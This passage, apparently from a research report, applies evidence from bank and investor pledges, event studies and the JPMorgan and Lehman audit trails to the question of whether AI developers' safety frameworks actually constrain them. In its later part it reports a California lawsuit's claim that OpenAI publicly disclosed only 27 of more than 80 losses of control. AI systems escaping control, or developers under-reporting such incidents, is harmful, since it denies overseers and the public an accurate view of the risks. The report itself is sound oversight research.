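The study is limited because it rests on only four adoption decisions, however many loans it covers. Banks had also adopted the principles partly in response to a Rainforest Action Network campaign, which might have led them to tighten their contracts even without the principles. *Does it pay to be Green?* (Power and Tandja-M., 2025) also found that borrowers from Equator banks paid lower margins. That supports the finding about prices, but a cheaper loan doesn't prove that a project did less damage.

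BankTrack, a campaign group, examined eight projects and found that none fully complied with the Equator Principles' climate requirements, though eight case studies cannot establish a breach rate. BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) counted 126 member institutions in June 2026, down from 138 after many banks, particularly American ones, left in 2024.

Several banks may arrange a single loan, and only some of them may have signed the Equator Principles. *Project financing in vanishing forests* (2026) therefore calculates the share of each loan's coordinating banks that have signed. A loan with one signatory among four such banks scores 0.25. Researchers can then test whether lending differs as the share of signatories rises.

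### Responsible investors' holdings

Investment companies have a similar pledge, the United Nations-backed Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI). Signatories promise to take ESG issues into account when they invest. They pay a fee and report on their progress each year.

Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022), in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, compared these promises with the shares that 684 signatories held. They averaged each company's ESG scores from three rating firms, on a scale where the average company scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. An investor's score is the average for the companies in its portfolio, weighted by the value of each holding. Signatories scored 0.06 higher than similar non-signatories, which is a small difference. The paper describes it as 120 percent above the average investor's score, but the percentage is large only because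 that average is 0.05.

Only signatories outside the United States had the advantage, and their scores also improved after they joined. American signatories scored no better than non-signatories and did not improve. Even those that reported applying ESG methods to all their shares had no significant advantage, and those that reported using none scored worse than investors that had never signed. American signatories' reports were therefore a poor guide to their holdings, and less reliable than those of signatories elsewhere.

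Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers’ Commitment to ESG*, followed 448 actively managed American funds for six quarters before and after signing. Quarterly net inflows rose by 4.9 percent of a fund's assets, which over six quarters would make a fund about a third larger than it would otherwise have been. The funds' holdings hardly changed. Their average score on one rating firm's ten-point scale fell by 0.04 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.02.

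The inflow estimate is less secure than the finding about holdings, because funds may sign when they are already starting a marketing campaign. ESG scores are also a crude measure of responsible investing. Kim and Yoon used scores from three firms, and the correlation between two of the firms' fund scores was only 0.07. But the funds did not improve on any of the three firms' scores, and they did not buy better-rated companies or sell worse-rated ones. They might have privately pressed companies to improve, which these data would not show.

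Many investors apparently found the pledge credible. Gibson Brandon and colleagues found that the American signatories that did least to apply the principles attracted the most new money. The PRI did not expel any signatory for failing its minimum requirements until September 2020.

### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The banking alliance closed before its first target date. Six major American banks and several others left from December 2024, according to BankTrack's *The NZBA's moment of truth*. In April 2025 the alliance gave its remaining members more flexibility over their climate targets, Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports. In August UNEP FI (2025), the United Nations body that supported the alliance, announced a vote on the alliance's future. The alliance ceased operations on 3 October, according to Bloomberg's *Bank Climate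 Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025), although the alliance's guidance remains public.

The departures let researchers run the earlier test in reverse. If membership had restrained lending to polluters, banks that left should have increased that lending relative to banks that stayed. The best comparison would again be between the two groups' loans to the same company in the same year. It should count only new loans, because loans made years earlier remain on a bank's books whatever its current policy.

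The American banks left just after Donald Trump, who wanted more oil and gas production, won the presidential election, so they might have expanded fossil fuel lending even if they had stayed. Canada offers a closer comparison, because several of its banks left early in 2025 while the largest, Royal Bank of Canada, initially stayed. But that comparison relies on a single bank over a short period.

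The alliance had no members after October 2025, so researchers can compare the last banks to leave only with banks that never joined or had left earlier. A bank may also keep its own targets after the alliance ends, so the test measures the effect of membership, which may be smaller than the effect of the bank's own climate policy.

### Three adopters among six developers

Finance has hundreds of banks and funds, many of which made no pledge. There are far fewer leading AI developers, and nearly all of them have a safety framework. A *permutation test* shows how little can be concluded from such a small group.

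Suppose that three of six developers have frameworks, and that the outcome is each developer's average number of days from the end of a model's safety evaluation to its release. Suppose also that the adopters take 40, 35 and 30 days and the others take 20, 15 and 10. The adopters' average is 35 days and the others' is 15, a difference of 20 days.

If frameworks had no effect, each company would have taken the same number of days whether or not it had one. The researcher can therefore relabel any three companies as the adopters and recalculate the difference. The number of possible groups is

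6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

Only the real group gives a difference of 20 days or more. The *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if frameworks have no effect, is therefore 1 in 20, or 5 percent. This test cannot produce a lower value, even if all three adopters had waited 400 days. To also detect adopters releasing models faster than the others, the test would have to count differences in both directions, and the minimum would be 1 in 10. With five adopters among six companies, the minimum would be 1 in 6 even if the test counted only one direction.

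Studying more models doesn't solve the problem of having few developers. With ten releases from each company, researchers could measure its usual delay more precisely, but they would still have only six decisions about whether to adopt a framework.

Adoption dates could provide more information. If six developers adopted frameworks at six different times, there are 720 possible orders of adoption. A test of whether each company's conduct changed just after it adopted its framework could therefore reach a p-value as low as 1 in 720. But this assumes every order was equally likely, which is doubtful if the more careful companies adopted first.

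Developers also copy each other, so a company without a framework may run the tests that its rivals describe in theirs. Comparing companies with and without frameworks would then understate the frameworks' effect, as may have happened with Responsible Care.

### Comparing risks within one company

Researchers can compare different risks at the same company instead of comparing companies, as the banking study compared targeted sectors with others. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 but kept cybersecurity. A researcher could count the tests for each risk before and after that date. If persuasion testing fell relative to cybersecurity testing, the framework may have been leading OpenAI to test for persuasion more than it otherwise would have. Anything that affected both kinds of testing equally, such as a new chief executive or a larger budget, would cancel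 out.

However, companies do not choose the risks in their frameworks at random. A company may drop a risk because it has come to consider it less serious, and would then test for it less even if the framework still covered it.

Moving staff between risks can also exaggerate the effect. Suppose a company has ten people testing for covered risks and ten testing for others. After adopting a framework, it moves two from the second group to the first. The covered risks gain two testers and the others lose two, so the comparison gives an effect of four testers, although the company has hired no one. Researchers should therefore report the change in each group as well as the difference between the two changes.

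### Comparing conduct before and after a clause changes

If a rule does not constrain a company, loosening it should not change the company's conduct. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum time between rounds of testing from three months to six, so comparing the intervals before and after the change could show whether the old limit had been binding. If the intervals grew from about 90 days to about 160, for example, the old limit had probably made Anthropic test more often. If they stayed at about 90 days, it probably had not, unless Anthropic kept to the old schedule out of habit.

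Other changes at the same time can easily distort such a comparison. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay nine months after dropping its promise to pause, so a count of announced delays before and after the change might suggest that the promise had discouraged delays. Researchers need several observations on each side of the change, and a second series that the change did not affect, such as the time between tests at another developer whose rules stayed the same.

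### Seoul signatories that published late or never

All the Seoul signatories promised to publish a framework, so comparing them with each other partly controls for willingness to promise. METR listed twelve that had published one by December 2025, six that had not, and two that are hard to classify. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A researcher should decide how to count these two before looking at their conduct.

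Eighteen companies can be divided into twelve publishers and six non-publishers in 18,564 ways, so the main obstacle is no longer the number of companies but how much the two groups differ. The non-publishers include Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China, which work under different laws from the leading American developers and may have less dangerous models to test.

Matching would make the comparison fairer. A researcher could pair each developer that published a framework late or not at all with an earlier publisher whose models had similar abilities at the time. With five pairs, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the "earlier" and "late or missing" labels within the pairs, so the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. Late publishers are especially useful because researchers can observe them before and after they publish a framework, as in the study of the Equator banks.

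The three designs need different data:

| Comparison | Outcomes to measure | Public evidence | Evidence mostly inside companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered and uncovered risks | Number of tests, use of outside testers, staff time | Tests and outside testers named in system cards | Unreported tests, staff time, computing power |
| Before and after a clause changes | Days between testing rounds, days from evaluation to release | Versions of the framework, release dates | Dates of most tests, planned release dates |
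| Seoul signatories that published early, late or never | Testing by outsiders before release, prompt publication of results, days from evaluation to release | Framework publication dates, release dates, system cards | Dates of most tests, unpublished results |

The number of days between evaluation and release would be a useful common measure, but outsiders usually know only the release date. Researchers would also have to decide which evaluation to count from, since a company may test early versions for months and the final version for a day. They would need the planned release date too, to separate careful review from other causes of delay. A regulator could collect these dates from every developer and give researchers confidential access, much as the European Central Bank's loan register let researchers study banks that would not have published their individual loans.

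## What share prices reveal about a commitment

There are too few AI developers for most comparisons between companies, but an *event study* can start with one. It compares how a company's share price moves around news with how it moves on ordinary days. Investors lose money when they misjudge what a promise will cost, so they have reason to judge it carefully. If they expect a company to keep a promise that reduces its profits, the share price should fall when they hear of it, unless they also expect the promise to bring some benefit.

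### How an event study works

The method assumes, as MacKinlay (1997) explains, that rational investors' view of an event appears in prices immediately. It has five steps:

1. Find the first day on which investors could have learned the news, and drop cases where the company released other important news at the same time.
2. Use about 250 earlier trading days to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The result is a line, *R* = α + β*R*ₘ, where *R* is the share's daily return, *R*ₘ is the market's, α is a constant and β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent.
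3. Subtract this normal return from the actual one. The remainder is the *abnormal return*.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over a short window, often three days, in case the news leaked early or came out after trading closed.
5. Compare the total with ordinary noise. If abnormal returns usually have a standard deviation of *s* a day, their total over *L* days has one of about *s*√*L*.

In this invented example, a company worth $100 billion promises to delay its products for safety testing. Its β is 1.2 and its α is zero.

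| Day | Market | Normal return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Announcement | +1.0% | +1.2% | −1.5% | −2.7% |
| After the announcement | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Total | | | | −3.0% |

Investors seem to have reduced the company's value by about $3 billion over the three days, but chance alone would produce a change at least this large, up or down, about a quarter of the time. This assumes that the share's daily noise is 1.5 percent, which makes the noise over three days 1.5 × √3, or 2.6 percent.

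A single company's abnormal return can therefore seldom be interpreted on its own, so researchers usually average over many companies. If 25 companies made similar promises on different dates, the noise in their average would be 2.6 / √25, or about 0.5 percent, and an average fall of 3 percent would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

### What a price change can mean

Let *C* be the profit the company would lose by keeping its promise, *q* the probability investors give to its keeping it, and *B* the value of any benefit from making it, such as better staff or lighter regulation. Let *p* be the probability that investors had already given to the announcement. The change in the company's value is then

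Δ*V* = (1 − *p*) × (*B* − *qC*)

Suppose a company would gain $1 billion from making a promise and lose $4 billion from keeping it. If the announcement is a complete surprise and investors are sure the company will keep its word, the company's value falls by $3 billion. If they had already thought the announcement 80 percent likely, it falls by only $0.6 billion, because most of the loss was already in the price. If the announcement is a surprise but investors see only a one in four chance that the company will keep the promise, the expected cost equals the benefit and the price doesn't move.

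An unchanged share price after a company announces a commitment can mean that investors don't expect the company to keep its promise, that the rule doesn't require the company to change what it does, that investors already knew about the rule, or that they expect its benefits to equal its costs. A fall in the price is more informative, but it reflects only the cost to shareholders that investors expect, and they may be wrong. A rule that changed a company's conduct at little cost to shareholders would hardly affect the price.

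### Joining a climate programme

*Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth* (Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn, 2011) compares two kinds of promise. Companies that joined Climate Leaders, a US Environmental Protection Agency programme, had to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and then set a public goal for cutting them within five to ten years. Companies that joined Ceres, a network of environmental groups, endorsed ten general principles. The study covers 117 announcements from 1993 to 2008, after excluding 78 that coincided with other company news.

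Companies' shares fell by an average of about 1.0 percent when they joined Climate Leaders, and by about 1.1 percent when they later announced a specific goal. Outside the financial crisis of autumn 2008, 39 of the 58 companies that joined and 12 of the 16 that set goals had negative abnormal returns. Joining Ceres had no detectable effect on share prices.

This pattern would make sense if investors thought companies would keep measurable promises but saw general principles as empty talk. But the sample contains only 20 Ceres announcements. If share prices were as noisy as in the invented example, a study of 20 companies could easily miss an average loss of 1 percent.

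The losses also look too large to reflect only the cost of cutting emissions. The 58 companies that joined Climate Leaders lost an average of $3 billion in market value, or about $174 billion in total, although the typical goal was to cut emissions by around 15 percent over several years. Investors may have learned something else from the announcements. Prices fell further at companies whose governance rules gave shareholders less power, perhaps because investors took joining as a sign that managers would spend money as they pleased. Competitors' shares also fell when a company announced a goal, which suggests that investors expected regulation of the whole industry.

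Even if the promise caused the whole fall in share prices, that would show only that investors expected companies to spend money on it. Finding out whether the companies' emissions then fell requires emissions data.

### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies. They promised to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) found that shares in their companies gained 0.5 to 0.7 percent over two days relative to those of other companies. In the standard test, the gain was significant at the 1 percent level.

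That test can mislead when every company has the same announcement date. The signatories were mostly large companies, whose shares tend to move together for reasons unrelated to the statement. If the abnormal returns of *n* companies have a correlation of ρ with one another, the noise in their average is

*s* × √[(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*]

In a sample of 160 companies, suppose the random movement in each company's two-day return has a standard deviation of 2 percent. If the returns are independent, the standard deviation of their average is 0.16 percent, so an average gain of 0.5 percent is more than three standard deviations. If each pair of returns has a correlation of just 0.05, the standard deviation of the average triples to 0.47 percent, and the same gain could easily be chance.

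Dammann and Lawrence checked for this problem by repeating the test on every other trading day of 2019, when there had been no statement. On 9 percent of those days, they found a significant gap of at least 0.5 percent, up or down. A second test, which treated all the signatories as a single portfolio, found no significant gain. They concluded that their result was not convincing evidence that the statement was more than cheap talk.

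Other researchers reached different conclusions about the same day. Glambosky, Jory and Ngo (2023), in *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation*, found gains of 0.24 to 0.40 percent among 163 signatories and took them as a sign of investors' approval. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, found no significant gain, according to Dammann and Lawrence. Because these studies all analyze one event, the number of studies cannot settle the question.

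The sixteen AI companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks also made that promise together, so an event study of it would have only one date, however many companies it included.

### One company's accident and other companies' shares

Investors' reactions to accidents can show whether an industry's promises have changed its reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied 92 accidents that hurt or killed at least one person at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they measured the five-day abnormal returns of the other companies in a sample of 735 with chemical operations, which gave 30,751 observations.

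Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, an accident at one chemical company reduced the value of other companies in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3 percent on average. The average loss was about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care in late 1989, and negligible after that.

Barnett and King measured how much each accident hurt other companies' share prices, not whether companies had fewer accidents. That effect could shrink for two reasons. Investors might have believed that the industry had become safer, so that one accident no longer suggested more to come. Or they might have expected less public anger and less new regulation, because companies had become better at dealing with the public.

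The evidence favours reputation over safer conduct as the explanation. Responsible Care's first code dealt with outreach to local communities, and the association paid for advertising while its members gave thousands of plant tours. After the programme began, accidents at member companies did less harm to share prices in the rest of the industry. But when another company had an accident, members' shares fell no less than non-members'. If investors had considered members safer, members' shares should have fallen less. Barnett and King also favoured outreach as the explanation, though they did not measure how much of it each company did. The studies that found no reduction in members' pollution are consistent with this explanation, but the fragile evidence of fewer accidents suggests that safer conduct may also have contributed.

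The data set is less informative than its size suggests, because all the observations for one accident cover the same few days. Only about 4 percent of the observations, equivalent to roughly four average accidents, come from before Bhopal, so the earliest figure, 0.3 percent, is very uncertain. The later fall might also have come from fading memories of Bhopal. Barnett and King found no significant gradual decline over time, but the programme's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes around its start date.

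The same design would suit AI once there are more listed developers and more incidents. A researcher could measure how far an incident at one developer lowers the others' share prices, before and after they set up a joint safety programme. A smaller fall would benefit their shareholders but not necessarily the public. If the programme protects every company from the consequences of one member's accident, the others have less reason to press that member to be careful.

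### Three AI decisions

Anthropic's shares have traded since 19 November 2026, when the company had a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). OpenAI appears still to be privately held. Of the three most relevant announcements of 2026, only the last therefore has a direct share price:

| Date | Announcement | Price of the company's own shares | Main obstacle |
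|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | None | Only its investors' shares traded |
| 7 August | OpenAI restricts work on Astra | None | Altman had disclosed a training pause by 30 July |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | Available | Six days of earlier trading, and other news |

The February announcement would have been the most useful test. If investors had believed that Anthropic would pause and that pausing would be expensive, removing the promise should have raised the company's value. If they had never believed this, the price should not have moved much. For a listed company, deleting a promise is a cleaner test than making one, because it is less likely to improve the company's reputation at the same time.

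### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.86 percent on the day it announced the delay, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The abnormal return was 14.4 percent if the shares normally moved one for one with the index, or 13.0 percent if they normally moved twice as far.

Six days of trading are too few to estimate β or the ordinary noise. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn required at least 100 earlier daily returns. The few days available suggest that the noise was very large. On the previous trading day the shares had risen 10.98 percent and the index 2.31 percent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026), an abnormal return of 8.7 percent if β is 1. Earlier that week the price had touched $73.85, below the $83 at which the company first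 sold its shares (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). Early prices can also reflect changes in the supply of shares. Staff could sell 10 percent of theirs on the first day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026).

Other news makes the rise even harder to interpret. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. 24/7 Wall St. reports that shares in two internet security companies, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, rose 11.0 and 10.2 percent on the same day, which Anthropic's delay is unlikely to explain. Measuring price changes over a longer window would not help, because news about cryptography was still moving prices on 3 December, when Anthropic's shares reached another record.

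Nolan reports that the share price rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened, after Amodei had published his essay. If investors absorb news at once, something other than the essay caused more than half of the day's gain. The essay also contained several pieces of news, including the transfer of more than 100 employees to safety and security work and a proposal for new laws. The delay was partly old news, since Anthropic had disclosed much of it in its prospectus.

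The rise is therefore not evidence that the delay cost nothing. Investors may have thought better security was worth the lost time, or they may have been buying for unrelated reasons. Even if those explanations could be ruled out, the result would be about a voluntary decision, because Anthropic's policy did not require the delay.

Future changes to the policy will be easier to study, but only if they matter a great deal to investors. Suppose daily noise in the share price settles at 3 percent. In a one-day window, a single announcement would have to move the price by about 5.9 percent to be significant at the 5 percent level, which is $88 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. Averaging over nine similar announcements would reduce the detectable effect to about $29 billion each. But Anthropic took almost three years to publish the first nine versions of its policy, and most of the changes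 were far too small to move its value by that much.

### OpenAI's value in Microsoft's share price

Without a share price for OpenAI, a researcher might look at Microsoft, its best-known listed investor. The effect on Microsoft's price of a loss at OpenAI is

Microsoft's stake × OpenAI's loss / Microsoft's value

Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, and later fundraising has probably reduced that share. The other figures are round assumptions: OpenAI is worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed; Microsoft is worth $3.5 trillion; and the daily noise in Microsoft's share price is 1.5 percent.

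If a promise reduced OpenAI's value by 3 percent, the loss would be $45 billion. Microsoft's share of that loss would be about $12 billion, or 0.35 percent of Microsoft's own value. This is less than a quarter of the ordinary daily noise in Microsoft's share price, so nobody could detect it.

For the effect to reach two standard deviations, Microsoft would have to lose 3 percent, or $105 billion. OpenAI would then have to lose $389 billion, about 26 percent of its value. The conclusion does not depend much on the assumptions:

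| Assumptions | Loss at OpenAI needed to show up in Microsoft's price |
|---|---|
| As above | 26% |
| Microsoft's daily noise is only 1% | 17% |
| OpenAI is worth only $850 billion | 46% |
| Microsoft's stake is only 20% | 35% |

Only a disaster or a long halt would likely cost OpenAI that much. Microsoft also sells computing power to OpenAI and competes with it for customers, so a pause could reduce one part of Microsoft's income and increase another. A fall in a developer's value has even less effect on the share prices of investors with smaller stakes. If a stake in Anthropic made up 2 percent of an investor's value, a 10 percent fall in Anthropic's value in February would have lowered that investor's share price by only 0.2 percent.

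### Private share sales and prediction markets

Private companies' shares change hands when the companies raise money or let employees sell shares. These prices measure the developer's own value, so the effect of a policy change isn't diluted, but they are usually months apart. If a developer's value typically varies by 60 percent a year, the noise over six months is 60 × √0.5, or 42 percent, which would hide any plausible effect of a policy change. The buyers may also have agreed the price weeks before the sale, and the company often decides who can buy and what they can find out. Brokers sometimes quote prices more often, but a quote based on a handful of small trades may not reflect the latest news.

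Prediction markets can show whether a commitment binds more directly than share prices can, because traders can bet on a company's conduct instead of its profits. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a developer releases its next model by the end of June, and nothing otherwise. If the price falls from 70 to 55 cents when the developer promises longer testing, traders think the promise has made a release by that date about 15 percentage points less likely.

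The prices are reliable only if enough informed people trade. In a small market, one determined trader can move the price, and the developer's own employees may know far more than anyone else. The contract must also define "release" and "next model" precisely, or traders will be betting partly on how the organisers interpret those words. Promises about rare dangers are even harder to assess this way, because a contract on whether a company will halt development might not pay out for years, and few people want to tie up their money for that long.

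Two conditional contracts on a June release might give a direct estimate of the counterfactual. One would count only if, at the end of March, the developer still had its promise to halt, and the other only if it had dropped the promise by then. Traders would get their money back on the contract that didn't count. Prices of 50 and 65 cents would mean that traders considered a June release 15 percentage points more likely if the developer dropped the promise. But a developer might drop its promise because it had a dangerous model almost ready to sell. The second contract would then have a higher price even if the promise had never restrained the developer.

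## Internal records and insiders

People inside a company can use its *audit trail*, the dated records that staff make as events happen, to check whether a rule changed a decision, rather than inferring it from share prices or release dates. These records can show who decided what and on what evidence. They can also reveal events that leave no public trace, such as near misses, objections from people who lacked the power to stop a launch, and *overrides*, which are recorded decisions to exceed, waive or raise an internal limit.

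Companies seldom publish their internal records. Two of the best examples come from banks that had to disclose theirs after enormous losses. JPMorgan disclosed its records to the US Senate, and Lehman Brothers disclosed its records to an examiner whom a bankruptcy court had ordered to find out why the bank failed.

### JPMorgan's limits in early 2012

In 2012 a small group of traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on contracts that insure against companies defaulting on their debts. One trader's positions were so large that rivals called him the London Whale. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained the bank's emails, risk reports and recorded calls, and published its findings in March 2013.

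The office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April 2012, or about four times per trading day. One position can exceed several limits every day for weeks, so the count is higher than the number of separate decisions, but managers still had many occasions to order the traders to cut back. Instead, the portfolio roughly tripled in the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value.

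In January the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit on value at risk, an estimate of the loss on an unusually bad day. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the chief risk officer raised the limit to $140 million until the end of the month. According to the request they approved, a new model would soon lower the office's figure. When the model took effect, the figure fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions. In May the bank returned to the old model, which raised the office's average for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

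The records also show that managers dismissed a warning. In late February another measure showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss, but a senior risk officer in the office wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage". Trading stopped on 23 March because the head of the office ordered it, not because of a limit.

The bank's federal supervisor had regularly received reports listing the breaches but did not follow them up, which shows that access to an audit trail is of little use if nobody studies it.

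### Lehman's limits in 2006 and 2007

Lehman's most important limit was on its "risk appetite", a single figure that combined several kinds of possible loss across the bank. Its risk managers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that this was a hard limit, whereas value at risk was more of a "speed bump". *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) found that managers treated the risk appetite limit as a soft guideline. They raised it three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion. This was a 74 percent increase, although a senior executive had spoken of increasing the bank's risk appetite by 15 percent a year.

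Lehman first raised the limit to $3.3 billion. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion. Lehman also changed how it calculated the limit. Under the old method, the new limit would have been several hundred million dollars lower.

In May 2007 Lehman committed to buying the property company Archstone. It left the riskiest part of its commitment, a $2.3 billion stake, out of its risk figures until August. Including the stake would have immediately shown that the bank was over its risk limit. After Lehman included it, the bank stayed over the limit for several more months and then raised the limit again.

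Lehman's stress tests, which estimated its losses in a crisis, had a similar gap. They left out commercial property and private equity, the investments Lehman was expanding. In 2008, staff ran two experimental tests that included these investments, but senior managers never saw the results. The added investments accounted for about four fifths of the possible losses in each test ($7.4 billion of $9.4 billion and $10.9 billion of $13.4 billion).

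One of Lehman's limits clearly bound the bank for a time. It capped how much Lehman could commit to a single loan, and it forced the bank to turn down large deals or take a smaller part in them. Lehman had told outsiders that it would waive this limit only in "rare circumstances", but in late 2006 managers stopped enforcing it because the bank was losing too many opportunities. In the terms of the earlier model, the limit had a high shadow price, which is why managers set it aside. Comparing versions of the written policy would not have revealed this, because Lehman changed only its practice.

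The records also show that if Lehman exceeded its overall limit, a committee of the bank's top executives, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer had to decide what to do. The people who had chosen to grow quickly therefore also decided whether the growth had gone too far.

Valukas nevertheless found too little evidence to support a legal claim against the executives over the risk limits. The limits were not legal requirements, and American courts give managers wide freedom to make business decisions that turn out badly. Executives had told the board that the bank was taking more risk, though not how far or for how long it had exceeded its limits. The directors generally said they would have wanted to know about serious and lasting problems of this kind, but would not necessarily have acted on them.

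Internal criticism is stronger evidence when it was written before the strategy began to fail. Antoncic's disagreement over the limit appears in emails from November 2006, when the strategy still looked profitable. A risk manager's statement that "decision-making was dominated by the business" is weaker evidence because he wrote it on 1 September 2008, two weeks before the bankruptcy, when he had good reason to distance himself from the decisions.

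### Signs of a limit that does not bind

Suppose a company's limit is 100 and its measured risk is 120. It can get back within the limit by taking less risk, raising the limit or changing how it measures risk. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the amounts by which each of these closes the gap. The share that comes from an actual reduction in risk is

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

If the company sells assets that reduce its risk by 5, raises the limit by 10 and adopts a model that lowers the measured risk by another 5, the share of the adjustment that comes from reducing risk is 5/20, or 25 percent. A share near 100 percent over many breaches would mean that the limit usually forces the company to reduce its risk. When JPMorgan's value at risk exceeded the limit in January 2012, the share was close to zero.

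The records of the two banks suggest several warning signs, but each can also have an innocent explanation:

| Sign in the records | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Managers grant every override | Staff request only those with a strong case | Proposals that staff dropped because of the limit |
| The limit rises after each breach | The company can now safely bear more risk | An analysis from before the breach that supports a higher limit |
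| A new method lowers the measured risk | The old method was wrong | Later losses compared with both methods' forecasts |
| The total leaves out a large risk | The computer systems are out of date | How quickly staff corrected the omission, and who knew of it |
| The people who want the risk also approve the overrides | They are careful people | Cases in which they refused |

Dropped proposals are easy to overlook. If managers approved all 20 override requests in a year but staff abandoned another 50 plans because they expected a refusal, the limit had a large effect, even though it would look worthless from the list of overrides alone.

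Investigators opened these two banks' records because the banks had lost so much money. Other banks may have raised their limits just as often and still made a profit, or kept to their limits and avoided a disaster, but their records stayed closed. The two cases therefore show how a limit can fail, but not how often limits fail or how reliably each sign predicts failure.

### The records needed from an AI developer

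The equivalent records at an AI developer would answer many of the questions that system cards and announcements leave open:

| Record | What it could show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and final decisions on capability thresholds, with dates and objections | Whether judgements changed as a launch approached | Most final decisions, but few objections |
| Override requests, including refused and withdrawn ones | Whether anyone ever said no | Only what companies volunteer, such as Anthropic's late round of testing |
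| Every planned release date, with the reason for each change | How long a rule delayed a model | Almost nothing |
| Computing power reserved, used and held back | What a pause cost | Announcements of pauses, without totals |
| Near misses | How often safeguards failed without causing public harm | Some incidents at some developers |

Release dates would be especially informative. If an April schedule listed a 1 June launch, and a late May entry changed the date to 20 June because a required biology test was unfinished, the rule probably delayed the launch by 19 days. Computing logs are also valuable because machines create them automatically and they are harder to rewrite afterwards than meeting minutes.

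A record of objections should name the people who had the authority to act on them. OpenAI said in 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Its 2025 agreement with California requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. Such a committee's minutes would show whether it had ever delayed a release or only approved what managers proposed.

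### What investigations and lawsuits may bring out

The public is unlikely to see most of these records unless someone forces the companies to produce them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

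An investigation into whether companies misled consumers should reveal what the companies knew about their safeguards when they advertised them. Investigators have less reason to ask about delayed launches or unused computing power. Federal law keeps the documents confidential at this stage, so the public may see little of them unless the agency sues or publishes a settlement.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI has revealed that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to the state, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Anyone relying on the company's publications would therefore have known of about a third of these near misses at most.

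The lawsuit could bring out more evidence, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before a trial. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). To prove that, it needs to show what warnings OpenAI had and who received them. Its claim that OpenAI misled the public also makes records of internal doubts relevant. But much of what the two sides collect never becomes public, judges can seal trade secrets, and a settlement could end the case early.

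Other states may add to the record. According to the Florida Attorney General, the state's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding information about the Hugging Face attack, its Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

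Documents from a lawsuit need more caution than Valukas's report. Valukas was neutral, and he set out the evidence in detail even where he found no case against anyone. California is trying to win, so its complaint includes the most damaging material. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Without equally complete records from the other developers, nobody can tell whether 80 incidents is an unusually high number.

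Legal demands can also make later records less useful, because staff who expect a prosecutor to read their emails may raise doubts by telephone instead. Records from before July 2026 are therefore likely to be more candid than later ones.

### What employees can report

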